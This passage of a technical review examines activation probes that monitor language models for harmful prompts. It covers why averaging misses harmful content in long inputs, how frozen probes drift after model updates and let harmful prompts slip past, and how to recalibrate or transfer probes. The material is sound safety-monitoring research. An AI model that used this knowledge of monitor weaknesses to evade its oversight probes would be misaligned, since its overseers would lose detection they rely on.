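Averaging explains part of the problem. Suppose a probe gives 20 suspicious tokens a score of 5 each and every other token a score of −1, and the program flags a prompt if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the program flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear in a prompt of 10,000, the average is about −0.99, so the program doesn't flag it. Lowering the cut-off to −1 would flag the long prompt, but it would also flag many harmless short ones.

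Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum, which would be 5 for both prompts. A long harmless text is more likely than a short one to contain a stray high score, so another of their designs limits the effect of such scores by averaging over windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum. Training directly on long inputs was also possible, but it cost more than ten times as much.

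The new designs improved results on long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to generalize broadly. The methods only partly solved the problems with multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and they did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two methods by setting two cut-offs on the probe's score. The program sends prompts that score between the cut-offs to Gemini and uses the probe's classification for the rest. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. This arrangement suits inputs unlike the training data only if their scores fall between the cut-offs, because an input with a confident but wrong score never reaches Gemini.

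### Updated backbones

After a head is trained, developers may compress or fine-tune the backbone, or replace the backbone with a new release. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, froze the probes, and applied them after 12 kinds of update to the models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases, whereas LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43 per cent and QLoRA in 54 per cent.

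Most of the information was still in the updated model, but its location had changed. In a sample of cases, probes retrained on that model recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Large drops in performance were more common on some tasks than others, occurring in 57 per cent of cases for personal information but only 8 per cent for requests the model should refuse.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost the opposite pattern. They set each probe's cut-off to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and the cut-off through 16 public model updates. In 18 tests, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. But the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the tests and fell by more than half in another. Some of the results were as follows:

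| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 times | 39.6% and 79.1% | 0.917 and 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 times | 41.3% and 68.1% | 0.920 and 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 times | 37.1% and 42.7% | 0.909 and 0.913 |
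| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 times | 77.3% and 83.9% | 0.981 and 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% and 36.5% | 0.978 and 0.973 |

The last row is the most worrying for safety, because the probe detected half as many harmful prompts as before and its AUROC would not have revealed the drop.

It isn't clear why the ranking held up in Shire and Kim's experiments but so often failed in Duan's. The choice of layer can't explain much, because Shire and Kim also tested many other layers, and only 2 of 156 combinations in their first set of updates met Duan's criteria for a failed probe. Shire and Kim used more training examples, tested only the detection of harmful prompts, and averaged hidden states over many tokens, whereas Duan used only the last prompt token. Any of these differences could matter, and neither paper separates their effects.

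The two problems need different repairs. If only the threshold has moved, a developer can run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new cut-off that flags 1 per cent of them. With 1,000 prompts, that is close to the tenth-highest score. This needs no new labels. In the nine tests on the first set of updates, it brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

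If the ranking has failed, Duan runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped states. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps preserve AUROC but not the threshold. With maps fitted by ridge regression, the share of harmless prompts flagged was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases they tried. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold.

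### Moving to a different backbone

A new backbone also makes the labels out of date for heads that predict a model's own failures. A better model may solve many tasks that its predecessor failed, so even a head that predicted the old model's failures perfectly would send too many tasks to a tool or a larger model. A request that is harmful or lacks a detail stays that way after an update, so the experiments on harmful prompts can't reveal this problem.

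Labelling tasks for a new model takes longer than training the probe. The probe of Sun and colleagues trains in seconds, while full fine-tuning took hours on four GPUs, but both methods require running the new model on the training tasks to see which ones it fails. If each of 900 answers takes 500 tokens, at 5 to 50 milliseconds per token, generating them one at a time takes between 40 minutes and 6 hours. Generating them in batches would be faster, as would labelling fewer tasks, since the probe also worked with 90. Replacing a head therefore takes less time than repeating fine-tuning, which also needs example runs with tools, but the difference is smaller than one would expect from the training times alone.

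A linear map can also carry a probe from one model to another. If h′ is the new model's hidden state and Ah′ + b approximates the old one's, the old probe's score becomes

w·(Ah′ + b) + c = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·b + c)

The result is an ordinary linear probe for the new model, with its own direction and constant. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a probe moved this way from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Both models are tiny by current standards. *PRISM* (2026) fits a similar map on harmless inputs to carry steering directions from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, because the two models represent information in different coordinates.

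A map of this kind transfers a probe to another model, but the probe still predicts the labels it was trained on. Developers want this when detecting harmful requests, but a capability head moved from a 4B model to a 32B model would still predict where the 4B model fails.

### Does freezing help under shift?

The changes discussed so far hurt heads, but new conditions can also hurt fine-tuned models, and freezing the weights may prevent some of that damage. The main evidence comes from image recognition. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with a linear head on frozen features, using ten tests with images unlike those in training, such as sketches instead of photographs. On familiar images, fine-tuning averaged 85 per cent accuracy and the head 83. On the changed images, fine-tuning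 averaged 59 per cent and the head 66.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features for inputs like the training data but not for other inputs. For example, a small network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the features are ideal and only the head v still has to be learned. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

Training the head alone gives v = 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2, and with very small steps it ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 in the training data, so b₂ stays at 1. The fine-tuned network is correct on all the training data, but it outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1).

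Training the head first sets v to 2 before fine-tuning begins, so the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing in this network. In real networks, this order reduced the change in features by a factor of 10 to 100. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 on changed ones, and it also beat training the head alone. However, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better than the frozen head on new images when the pretrained features were weaker or the new images closely resembled the old ones.

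The language-model experiment by Chen and colleagues had the opposite result. LoRA gained almost 14 points on newly written decision rules, while retrained output rows gained nothing. This is compatible with the theory, which assumes that a linear head on the pretrained features can already solve the new cases, because in this experiment it apparently couldn't. The model also started with pretrained output rows for the answer letters, so LoRA didn't have to learn a head from scratch, and learning one from scratch causes the distortion in the small network above.

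The risk is greater when someone trains a new head together with the backbone, as Sood and Savelka did with their scoring head. Training that head alone before switching on LoRA would take little extra compute. Comparing the two methods on question sets from outside the training data would show whether the result from image recognition also holds here.
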